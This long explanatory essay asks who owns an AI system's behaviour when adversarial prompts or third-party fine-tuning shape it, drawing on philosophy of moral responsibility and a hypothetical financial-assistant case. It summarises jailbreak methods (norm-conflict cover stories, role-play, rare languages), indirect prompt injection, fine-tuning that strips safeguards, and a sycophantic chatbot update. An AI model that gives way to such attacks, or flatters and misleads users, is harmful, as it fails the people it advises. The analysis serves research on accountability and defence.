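# Whose behaviour is it? Attributing what an AI system does when adversarial prompts or third-party fine-tuning have shaped it

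## Who can shape what an AI system does, and why is authorship disputed?

A system or person is the author of a behaviour if the behaviour is properly their own, rather than something that merely came about through them. Authorship matters in practice for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because several parties with different aims can change what a model does. One organisation trains it, another may retrain it for a particular trade or build it into a product, and anyone with access can then type what they like into it. If the output does harm, each party can blame the others, often with some justification.

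### Weights and text

A language model consists of a fixed procedure for calculation and a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that the procedure uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes layers of connected nodes in which each weight sets the strength of one connection. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly when the model gets something wrong.

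In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer (the organisation that trains the original model) runs billions or trillions of examples through the model. For text, the model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that continues "to be or not to" with "the". The training algorithm measures a large error and adjusts the weights to make "be" more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is bad at refusing harmful requests.

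Post-training turns that predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, rewards responses that people prefer and penalises ones they don't. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, explains that a language model could continue any input, but training on conversations has it play a single participant, "the assistant". A stable character of this sort is called a persona. Any further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset is called fine-tuning, and people other than the developer can do it too.

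A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the text it receives varies. A company that builds a product on a model usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, gives a sample that begins "You are a helpful financial assistant". The user's prompt is whatever a person then types. The model also receives the earlier turns and any web pages or files it opens, and it has no separate channels for instructions and information.

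The model computes p(next token | x, θ), a probability for every token it could produce next, where x is all the text so far and θ is the model's weights. The software picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to x and repeats. Both θ and x enter the calculation at every step, so no part of an answer comes from the weights alone or from the prompt alone. One can ask how the answer would change with a different prompt and the same weights, or with different weights and the same prompt. But the answer can't be divided into a percentage from the prompt and a percentage from the weights, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a percentage from its width and a percentage from its height.

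Similar odd behaviour in chatbots can have different causes. Grok, xAI's chatbot, repeatedly brought up conspiracy claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, which CSET traces to sabotage of its system prompt. In April 2025 ChatGPT became excessively flattering after OpenAI changed its post-training, and the company had to restore an earlier version. The fault was in Grok's prompt but in ChatGPT's weights, though to a user both looked like a chatbot with a strange new personality. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how people see system prompts, notes that users may attribute behaviour to the model's inherent nature when it came from instructions they cannot see.

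### The parties and what each controls

Five kinds of party have a hand in this.

| Party | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the original weights and the post-training | How others will use the model |
| Fine-tuner | The further training, and so the new weights | How the original came about, and which safeguards the new training weakened |
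| Deploying company | The system prompt, the filters, the tools and documents the model can reach | Weaknesses that only the developer or fine-tuner knows of |
| User | The prompts, and what happens to the answer | The system prompt, and the model's known failings |
| Outsider | Text on a web page, in an email or in a file that the model reads | The rest of the conversation |

One organisation can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and also runs ChatGPT. The terms for these roles vary. OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer who builds on its models, while Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls such a customer an "operator". *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another organisation's model, including both fine-tuners and people who only wrap new software around it.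 By early 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of existing ones. Fine-tuning is also cheap, as the post-training improvements the paper discusses typically cost under 1% of the original training.

The deploying company can do damage without access to the weights. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, points out that a well-aligned model can still work against its users if the system prompt puts, for example, engagement ahead of accuracy.

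Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, follow the chain from developer to deployer to user and add the recipient, who feels the effects but had no part in producing them. Developers know their models' failings but not how the models will be used, while users know the uses but may not know the failings. No party has all the relevant information, and some risks arise only when different parties' contributions interact, so none of them could have found the problem by checking its own work.

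How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it releases the model. It can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive answers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes a strong claim about the developer's role, that every feature a user relates to is one the developer "chose, maintains, and may revise".

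A hosted assistant's developer largely determines its behaviour, but does not intend all of it. In April 2026, according to CSET, two post-training processes compounded each other and left OpenAI's GPT models obsessed with goblins, presumably by accident. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the company's own rules, and that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers later.

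The claim does not hold for open-weight models, because the developer cannot maintain or revise a copy on someone else's machine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could withdraw its flattering ChatGPT update but could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to focus on decisions they make before release, such as what goes into the training data, because they cannot revise these afterwards and will struggle to trace modified versions of the model.

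Some of a developer's decisions last through later fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities through later fine-tuning as comparable models with post-training safeguards. Casper and colleagues caution that filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge, but much less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to refuse. A developer can therefore probably limit what a stranger's fine-tuned version knows about pathogens, but has much less control over whether it gives honest financial advice.

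### Changing the text and changing the weights

Adversarial prompting is giving a model text intended to make it break its developer's rules. When a user does this to get something the model was trained to refuse, the prompt is called a jailbreak. The prompt does not change the model's weights, so a new conversation without it starts from the same model.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads during a task for the user, such as a web page. (Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for some attacks by the user.) The user is often the victim. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from its business customers, then those from users. Under this ranking, web pages, files and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

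OpenAI's list of risks also shows how unsettled authorship is. It lists a model that follows instructions hidden in a website under "misaligned goals", alongside cases where the model pursues the wrong objective through its own misunderstanding. A model that follows a user's harmful request is listed under "harmful instructions". Yet one could easily argue that a model hijacked by an outsider is the clearest case of behaviour that is *not* its own. OpenAI sorts risks by how to reduce them, so its headings don't settle whose behaviour it is.

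Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the change persists through every later conversation. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can inspect the customer's training data, watch how people use the altered model and shut the model off. These checks can fail. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API so that it acted on harmful instructions. If someone downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, nobody is in a position to check. The fine-tuner can also remove any external filters, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make this laborious.

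Changing a model's weights or internal activity in ways its developer did not authorise is tampering. Much fine-tuning is not tampering, since developers often publish weights so that others can adapt them. However, Williams and colleagues describe research in which ordinary, harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards, so a fine-tuner can make a model less safe without meaning to or noticing.

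### A, B, C and the customer

In a hypothetical case, developer A publishes the weights of a general-purpose model. Company B downloads them, fine-tunes the model on records of conversations between financial advisers and their clients, adds a system prompt, and sells the result to advisory firms as an assistant. User C works at one of these firms and wants to sell a risky fund. C tells the assistant that a customer is wealthy, experienced and keen on risk, and that a supervisor has approved the purchase. All of this is false. The customer is retired and lives on her savings. The assistant recommends putting most of her money into the fund, and she follows the advice and loses the money.

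Suppose investigators can rerun the exchange with the original model and with B's version, many times over because of the random choices in the software, and they find this:

| | Honest description of the customer | C's misleading description |
|---|---|---|
| A's original model | Cautious advice | Advice with a clear warning |
| B's fine-tuned assistant | Cautious advice | Recommends the fund |

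B can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without C's lies, and C can truthfully reply that A's original model would have warned the customer. The bad advice required both B's training and C's prompt, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. If B's assistant had recommended the fund even when it was described honestly, C's lies would have made no difference to the advice. Likewise, B's fine-tuning would have made no difference if A's original model had recommended the fund based on C's description.

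### Cause, character and answerability

"Whose behaviour was it?" can mean at least three things in this case.

It can mean *what caused the output*. The reruns show, as well as any evidence could, that B's fine-tuning and C's prompt together caused it. A is also a cause, since the assistant would not exist without A's weights, but in that sense so is the electricity supplier. Evidence in real cases is rarely as clear as in this invented one. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that one reason may be the difficulty of proving a causal link.

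It can mean *whose character the output expresses*. Philosophers use the word attributability for an action's expressing the character or values of the one who did it. The table can be read in two ways here. B's assistant may be gullible, dropping its caution for anyone who claims a supervisor's approval, in which case C merely discovered this. Or it may be a competent adviser working from false information, as a careful human would be after a colleague had lied about a client. The fact that A's original kept its warning counts in favour of gullibility. How far it counts depends on what makes a trait a system's own, and on which system one means, because A's model, B's fine-tuned version and that version with B's system prompt may all behave differently. A simpler case is a prefill, which is text that someone else writes into the model's side of a conversation. OpenAI notes that customers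 using its API can send in "assistant" messages that the model never generated. The inserted words express nothing about the model, though the words it goes on to produce might.

It can also mean *who should answer for the harm*, a question of accountability about who may fairly be blamed, sanctioned or made to pay. The assistant has no money to refund the customer, so in practice the candidates are people and companies. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, discuss a similar case, in which a user asks a model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment works and then presents the result as an objective review. They hold the user responsible for the deceptive framing, but also assign some responsibility to the developer of a model that complies too readily and to an institution that lets unchecked output into serious work. In their view, sharing responsibility this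 way does not dilute it, and the shares are not equal. Reed and colleagues would similarly weigh each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, but would hold the regulated business that uses the AI (here, C's firm) primarily responsible.

Neither proposal depends on whether the output was in character for the model. That makes a common argument look weak, namely that C's prompt caused the bad advice, so the advice was not really the assistant's own, and B therefore owes the customer nothing. The advice may still have been the assistant's own if C's prompt only exposed a gullibility it already had. Even if the advice was wholly out of character, B may still owe the customer something, because B sold the assistant to firms that advise the public and could have tested how it responded when an adviser lied to it.

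## What would make a behaviour an AI system's own?

Most of the philosophy on whether an action was really someone's own concerns people, often people who have been hypnotised, brainwashed or very badly brought up. It is relevant to language models because fine-tuning looks rather like brainwashing. A third party changes what a system tends to do, and the system then does the new thing readily. Whether the comparison holds depends on what, if anything, made the old behaviour the system's own.

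### Attributability and accountability

The philosopher Gary Watson introduced the distinction between attributability and accountability in his 1996 article "Two Faces of Responsibility". According to Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an attributable action shows where a person stands on questions of value. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes the distinction as one between being responsible, which concerns a person's connection with her action, and holding her responsible, which concerns how her community may treat her.

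Whether a behaviour is an agent's own can differ from whether the agent is liable for it. When a four-year-old breaks her brother's toy out of spite, the spite is hers, but nobody would fine her. A haulage company may have to pay for a crash caused by one of its drivers, although the crash doesn't express the company's values.

In Watson's sense, conduct is attributable to an individual when judging the conduct means judging the individual "as an adopter of ends" (quoted on the philosophy blog The Fourth Heaven, 2008). A true description of the conduct is not enough, since a bridge can be truly described as unsafe without being judged morally. This standard is demanding for a language model, and some philosophers think no language model can meet it.

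Watson meant these as two kinds of responsibility, though *Two faces of responsibility for beliefs* notes that later writers have often treated them as competing theories. Reis-Dennis (2017) argues in *Responsibility and the shallow self* that blame, including anger and resentment, can be justified even when an action reveals nothing significant about the agent's values or will. If that is right, "it was out of character" is a weak excuse even for people.

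### Standing behind one's motives

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory ties ownership to a person's attitude towards their own motives. Someone can want a drug and also want that craving not to move them. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves a person to act. An unwilling addict takes the drug anyway, and so acts on a will that, as lecture notes from Pomona College put it, is not the one he wants to have. A creature with no second-order volitions is a wanton, who "does not care about his will", in the definition quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*. A wanton acts on his desires without any view on which of them should move him.

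Frankfurt later required that the person be wholeheartedly behind the desire and that the desire fit reasonably well with the rest of their psychology. If both conditions are met, he wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*).

Other philosophers developed this into the idea of a deep self, the part of a person's psychology that captures who they truly are. On the standard version, people act freely and responsibly exactly when their actions express their deep self. Zhang, in *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, points out that expressing the deep self seems neither sufficient nor necessary for responsibility. Susan Wolf's character JoJo grows up under an evildoing father who severely indoctrinates him, and he becomes an evildoer too. His cruelty expresses his deep self, yet one can doubt that he is fully to blame. Someone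 with a stomach ulcer who has resolved to give up spicy food, but adds too much red pepper out of weakness, acts against her deep self and is surely still responsible.

Zhang repairs the account by holding people accountable only if they are responsible for their deep self. At some point they must have had an unimpeded opportunity to develop and use an ability to shape themselves. Zhang also sets a high bar for what expresses a deep self. To value something deeply, a person must judge it good, want it for the reasons she thinks make it good, and be open to emotions about it, and the valuing must be part of what makes her who she is. Liking ice cream sandwiches enough to eat the last one in the freezer doesn't meet these conditions.

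A model that consistently puts honesty above flattery, and can explain why, has something that looks like a ranking of values. But its explanations are poor evidence that it endorses those values, because the same training produced both. In the case of the misled financial assistant, company B could have added a few hundred training examples in which an adviser explains why a supervisor's word deserves trust, and the assistant might then have given articulate reasons for its gullibility.

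### Responding to reasons

In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person has the control that responsibility requires if the process that leads to her action, which they call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is her own. Roughly, a mechanism responds to reasons if it would have led her to act differently given a good enough reason. This is usually true of ordinary deliberation but not of hypnotic suggestion.

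The financial assistant does fairly well on responsiveness, since its advice changed when C changed the apparent facts. A better adviser would also have treated an approval it couldn't check as a reason for suspicion, but plenty of human advisers wouldn't have done so either.

As Mele sets out their view, making the mechanism one's own also requires the agent to see herself as someone whose choices have effects in the world, and as a fair target for reactions such as resentment. She must have based these beliefs appropriately on her evidence, which seems to mean that she learned them partly from the results of her past actions. An assistant can write "I take responsibility for that mistake", but it could have learned the sentence from other people's apologies without ever making a mistake. However, some post-training rewards or penalises answers that the model itself produced, and it is not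 obvious whether this counts as learning from the consequences of one's actions.

Mele doubts that the origin of the beliefs matters much. He imagines Phil, a kind man who thinks, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a proper target for praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does on weekends, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. It would be odd to refuse him the credit because surgeons implanted the belief.

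### Having the right history

Mele does think that the origin of a person's *values* can matter. In his best-known case, which Cyr retells in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard and fully approves of her way of life. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but prefers other pursuits. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has psychologists find out what motivates Ann and neuroscientists replace Beth's competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of her new life just as Ann approves of hers. Frankfurt has to treat the two women alike, but many people feel that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's isn't.

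There is also a bloodier version, in which a very kind woman called Sally wakes up with a killer's values and murders her neighbour. From cases like these Mele concludes that someone is not responsible for an action if all of the following hold:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was herself responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, radically changed her values so that the action attracted her.
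4. Either the new values left her unable to do otherwise, in the sense of Martin Luther's "I can do no other", or she could do otherwise only because of other values that the manipulators had put there.

This rules out a certain kind of past but does not require an agent to have a past. Mele does not require more because of imaginary "instant agents", who come into existence fully formed. One example is the "minuteling", a cloned human body that lies unconscious for years until technicians load it with a copy of a real person's psychology. It then lives for a minute at most. Mele says he is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for a decision it makes in that minute.

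Minutelings are about the closest thing in this literature to a newly trained language model, which also starts with something like a psychology drawn from other people's lives. The second condition matters even more here, because hardly anyone would claim that A's original model was morally responsible for its own caution. So Mele's condition, as he states it, does not excuse a fine-tuned model, however drastic the fine-tuning.

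### The manipulation argument

Cases like Beth's play a part in a much older dispute. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people could be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the general form of an argument that incompatibilists build on manipulation:

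1. The manipulated agent is not responsible for the action.
2. In every respect relevant to responsibility, the manipulated agent is like an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore ordinary agents in a deterministic world are not responsible for their actions, and compatibilism is false.

With Beth as the victim, the second premise looks vulnerable, since most people have never had a set of values erased. Mele's zygote case closes that gap. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, so she creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring the event about. She does nothing further. Ernie grows up and makes decisions much as anybody else does, and Diana never overrode his character, because he had none when she did her work.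 Many people still feel that he isn't responsible. (Mele himself takes no side on whether responsibility and determinism are compatible.)

Derk Pereboom gets to the same conclusion in small steps. In all four of his cases, Professor Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill a person called White, but the source of the selfishness differs:

- Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning more egoistic just before he starts to think the matter over.
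- Manipulators programme Plum in advance to behave as they intend, much as Diana did with Ernie.
- Plum grows up in an egoistic society, which instils the same tendencies in him.
- Plum comes to have the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, with no manipulators in it.

Pereboom argues that no case differs from the next in any relevant way. If he is right, and Plum is not responsible in the case with the button, then Plum is not responsible in ordinary life either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors outside Plum's control determined the decision in every case.

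Adding chance does not obviously make an action the agent's own. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, who undergoes the same treatment as Sally but in a world with some real randomness. Until the last moment, she might kill either of two neighbours or pass out. She kills one, and she still doesn't seem responsible. Similarly, randomness in a language model's software may mean that the model could have given a different answer, but that doesn't make the answer its own.

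### Ways to resist the argument

The hard-line reply is to accept that Beth, Ernie and Plum are responsible. Frankfurt is committed to it in nearly every case, since he thinks only the agent's present psychology counts. Michael McKenna takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He begins with the ordinary Plum, where an open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny responsibility, and argues that the question remains open all the way back to the Plum with the button. McKenna also appeals to people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts do.

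The hard line is easier to accept if we can explain why it feels wrong. Fischer suggests that people sense the victim's lack of autonomy and mistake it for a lack of responsibility. People may also see that the manipulator is to blame and wrongly infer that the victim isn't. Some hard-liners accept part of the intuition. They say that Beth is responsible for what she now does, but less so than Ann, or that she isn't responsible for the character she acts from.

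Other philosophers agree that the victim isn't responsible but think she differs from other people. They may say that the manipulation bypassed her capacities for assessing and revising her own values. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, warns that bypassing can't remove responsibility by itself, because many everyday influences probably bypass people's judgement too. Mele's example is Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him about one resistible urge to snack a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Carl seems as responsible for those snacks as for any others. Mele's own condition therefore requires a radical change that leaves the person no alternative. Ernie is still a problem for bypassing views, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

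Or they may point to the manipulator. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) examines views on which being subject to another agent's will is what affects a person's responsibility. That would cover Ernie. The usual objection is the case of Natalie, who starts out as sweet as Sally was. One night an electromagnetic storm passes over her house and leaves her with the same murderous values as Sally. If Sally isn't responsible, then presumably Natalie isn't either, even though nobody caused the storm.

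### If fine-tuning excuses a model, does training?

A version of the manipulation argument puts the developer in Diana's place. Company A's training made the assistant cautious, and company B's fine-tuning made it gullible. Both companies chose data that suited their purposes and let an algorithm adjust the weights, without the model's consent. If B's training excuses the assistant by making the bad advice not really its own, A's seems to excuse it too, and then nothing a language model does is ever its own.

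Some philosophers accept this conclusion for machines in general. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that the robot still wouldn't be responsible, because engineering it is too much like what the dean did to Beth. To the objection that genes and upbringing shape humans as well, they reply that the kind of shaping matters. A soldier's son can adopt his father's values, kill for a living, and then become a peace activist after a crisis. They think a robot can't get rid of the goals its designers gave it. Even a robot that learns relies on an objective that someone else wrote, such as a reward function (a formula that scores its behaviour).

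They find support in an early passage by Mele about a devil who creates an agent with certain values already fixed. The agent did not yet have any control over its mental life for the devil to bypass, but Mele still calls such values compelled. This is weaker support than it seems for concluding that the agent isn't responsible. As De Marco points out, the passage concerns whether someone autonomously *has* a value, and having a value under compulsion is different from being unable to resist acting on it. Under Mele's later condition for responsibility, compelled values alone wouldn't excuse the agent. The argument also fits language models awkwardly, because the reward function operates during training and a model in use carries only the resulting weights, although the model can't decide to change those.

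Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion more directly. Designers determine in advance the beliefs and desires on which a machine bases its choices, so the machine is like a person who is being covertly manipulated. Courtenage exempts companies, though they are also artificial, because their wills depend on those of their human members. Courtenage also allows that a future machine's design might be abstract enough to leave it some freedom.

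Developers set broad aims for today's models, and training then produces traits that nobody asked for, such as the fascination with goblins that OpenAI's models developed. The models had no more say in that fascination than in being helpful. If what mattered were whether someone had deliberately shaped a trait, an accidental obsession would be more the model's own than the honesty its developer worked to instil, which seems wrong.

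A more promising reply is that forming a character differs from replacing one. Beth had values and lost them, whereas before A's training there was nobody who had values to lose. Mele's discussion of small children tests this idea well, because a small child, like a model, isn't responsible for the values it starts with. In his example, Mickey is a nice little boy who is only just becoming responsible for anything. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. McKenna's view is that the child in such cases got his original values by luck, so it can't matter how he got the new ones. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey, because the new values are radically unlike the old ones, he was unlikely to become nasty without the manipulators, and he had begun to shape his own behaviour by learning from its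 results.

The first two reasons apply almost unchanged to a drastically fine-tuned model. The third applies only if reward-based training counts as learning from results in the relevant way, which is doubtful. So there is some basis for treating fine-tuning differently from the original training, but the difference is a matter of degree. B's fine-tuning, which left the assistant cautious with honest descriptions, was a much smaller change than Mickey's. The reply also assumes that the model is the same system before and after fine-tuning. Whether it is is a separate question about identity.

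The bypassing reply does worse because it doesn't separate the developer's post-training from a stranger's fine-tuning. When pretraining starts, the model has no capacities for assessing values, so there is nothing to bypass. By the time post-training begins, the model can at least produce text that weighs one value against another, but the algorithm adjusts the weights without having to persuade it of anything. If that is bypassing, the developer's post-training does it as much as a stranger's fine-tuning does. If a model never has such capacities, nobody can bypass them.

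The remaining difference, between authorised and unauthorised influence, matters for accountability but doesn't settle whether a behaviour is the system's own. A developer authorises changes to its model through a licence or contract to which the model is not a party. Suppose B had stolen A's weights and run the same fine-tuning on them. The resulting assistant would have the same weights as the licensed one and would give C's customer the same advice, so it would be hard to say that the gullibility belongs to the licensed assistant but not to the stolen one. The theft would greatly affect what B owes A, and perhaps what A owes the customer.

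So the objection succeeds against anyone who would excuse a model *merely* because a third party gave it its traits. A hard-liner can answer it more easily, by saying that B's assistant owns its gullibility as fully as A's model owned its caution. This view is harsh on people, because Beth and Sally could be blamed for what others did to them. The view is less harsh on a model, because nobody proposes to imprison the model, and it doesn't excuse either company.

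In the debate about human responsibility, Todd imagines an all-knowing God who designs a universe in which Ernie will kill a man called Jones, and argues that such a God would have no standing to blame Ernie for it. Whether or not Ernie is blameworthy, a developer has similarly weak standing to blame a model for its bad character.

### Whether there is anyone there to own anything

All of this assumes that a language model is the kind of thing that could own an action. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that it isn't:

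1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to things.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Models of the current type have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
5. So they are not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

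Intentionality here means being about something. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to *her*, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer. They learn statistical relations among tokens, and although random sampling makes their output vary, "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Keshet thinks intermediate reasoning steps don't change this, because a model produces them the same way it produces the rest of its output. Keshet therefore leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

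The argument is strongest on commitment. Keshet notes that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. People are inconsistent too, but a person can still apply a correction a week later, while a model with fixed weights and no stored record of the exchange starts the next conversation without the correction.

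Other parts of Keshet's argument are weaker. Keshet describes training as predicting human-written text, with sampling only afterwards. That leaves out the post-training in which developers reward answers the model has generated. Keshet also answers compatibilists by saying that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern a model's behaviour. But Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness is whether the behaviour would change if the reasons did, and a statistical mechanism can pass it, as B's assistant partly did. Such a mechanism may lack any sense of the reasons *as* reasons, but it is very hard to tell from the outside whether anything has that sense.

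Not everyone thinks so much inner life is necessary. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin looks at how people hold one another responsible in practice and finds that these practices cultivate a limited kind of agency, which consists mostly of reliably behaving well. A robot would more easily qualify on this approach, because it would need to behave as moral rules require, and nobody would have to settle what its states mean to it.

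Neither side has a decisive argument. Keshet's fourth premise depends on a disputed theory of meaning, and many readers would think that an opponent who says good behaviour is enough has changed the meaning of "responsible". It would be unwise to base any practical decision on the assumption that language models are moral agents.

### What is left of "own"

If the sceptics are right, Watson's attributability does not apply to language models, because there is no adopter of ends to appraise. A behaviour can still be a system's own in a plainer sense, by expressing a disposition, which is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragility is one example. A wine glass that breaks when someone taps it with a spoon was fragile, but one that breaks under a truck may not have been especially so. A glass can be fragile without having ends, and no matter who made it.

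In this sense, a behaviour is a model's own to the extent that it comes from a stable tendency of the model rather than something peculiar to one occasion. One rough measure is the average probability of the behaviour, p(b | x, s, θ), over many inputs x from some range X, where b is the behaviour, s is the system prompt and θ is the weights. This average describes only the chosen combination of s and θ.

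This notion provides much of what people want from the question. It supports predictions, since a gullible assistant will probably fail its next customer too. An engineer can use it to decide whether to retrain the model or look at what happened in one conversation. Words such as "careful" and "reckless" remain useful, and Keshet agrees that people can judge a model's outputs as correct or appropriate. The notion even preserves something of Frankfurt's demand for integration, because one can check whether a tendency fits with the rest of the model's behaviour or appears only in one unusual kind of situation.

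A purely dispositional account of ownership leaves no room for desert or excuse. A glass is fragile even if someone else made it so. Likewise, on this account, an assistant's gullibility is its own even if it came from someone else's fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't excuse the assistant. That history still matters to accountability, because it helps show which company made the assistant gullible and whether that company should have known.

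The difficult part is choosing the range X. B's assistant looks like a careful adviser if the range contains only honest descriptions of customers, but it looks gullible if the range includes the half-truths that salespeople sometimes tell. Counting how often the bad advice appears doesn't settle the matter, because a glass that never leaves the shelf is still fragile. B sold the assistant to firms whose staff earn money by selling funds, so a fair test has to include advisers who tell half-truths.

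## Does an adversarial prompt reveal what a model is like, or make it act out of character?

C lied to company B's assistant, and it recommended the risky fund. The lies either exposed a gullible assistant or tricked a competent one. People disagree in the same way about almost every jailbreak. Which of these is true affects what B should do next, because a gullible assistant needs retraining, while a competent one needs a way to check what advisers tell it.

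### Two readings of a jailbreak

On the first reading, anything a prompt can draw out of a model was already among its dispositions, because a jailbreak doesn't change the weights. Models do learn about villains in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to the internal features that drive misbehaviour in some fine-tuned models, and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination.

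On the second reading, the prompt supplies a goal or a false belief, and the model is more like a person who has been coerced or deceived. A bank clerk hasn't shown that she is dishonest if she opens the safe at gunpoint or for a man with a convincing fake engineer's badge.

If anything a model can do counts as part of what it is like, the standard is too easy to meet. A model may repeat a vile sentence because a user asked it to, which shows only that it can produce the sentence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability, the ability to do something, from propensity, a tendency to do it. A successful jailbreak always demonstrates a capability. Showing a propensity also requires knowing how the model responds to similar prompts without the attacker's additions. If an attacker succeeds once in ten thousand attempts, the model has only a slight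 tendency to misbehave, but that one success can still harm someone. Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, compares the problem to password guessing, where a low chance of success per attempt doesn't stop someone who can keep trying.

The second reading assumes that a model has a settled character to depart from, which is less clear than it is in the clerk's case. We can say that she acted out of character because we have some idea of how she behaves when nobody is threatening or fooling her.

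### Setting a model's norms against each other

Developers use post-training to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. An attacker can exploit this by making refusal look unkind or obstructive, for example by presenting a harmful request as help for an anxious student practising for a debate. Attackers also disguise requests with odd spellings or rare languages, supply examples of compliance for the model to imitate, or give it a role to play. Millière considers exploiting conflicts between norms the most effective of these methods and the hardest to defend against.

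Millière argues that many of the cover stories are plausible, and that a real student with a real debate would create the same conflict, in reply to the objection that the model simply fails to notice when a story is absurd. Models can also usually spot an absurd story when asked directly whether it makes sense.

People often face such conflicts. The philosopher W. D. Ross gives the example of someone who could prevent a serious accident by breaking a promise to be somewhere. A sensible person weighs both duties and prevents the accident. Con artists exploit the same kind of conflict when they pose as a colleague with an urgent deadline, which sets an employee's wish to help against the company's security rules. The trick works best on people who are tired or rushed. An employee with a moment to think can ask what would happen if she refused, or whether there is a safer way to help.

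Millière argues that training on human preferences gives a model no such step, so the model acts on whichever disposition the prompt triggers most strongly. This is what he means by calling alignment shallow. The training leaves harmful capabilities in place and mainly changes the first few words of the model's replies to sensitive requests. It also generalises only to prompts that resemble those in the training data, so the developer has to patch each new attack as it appears.

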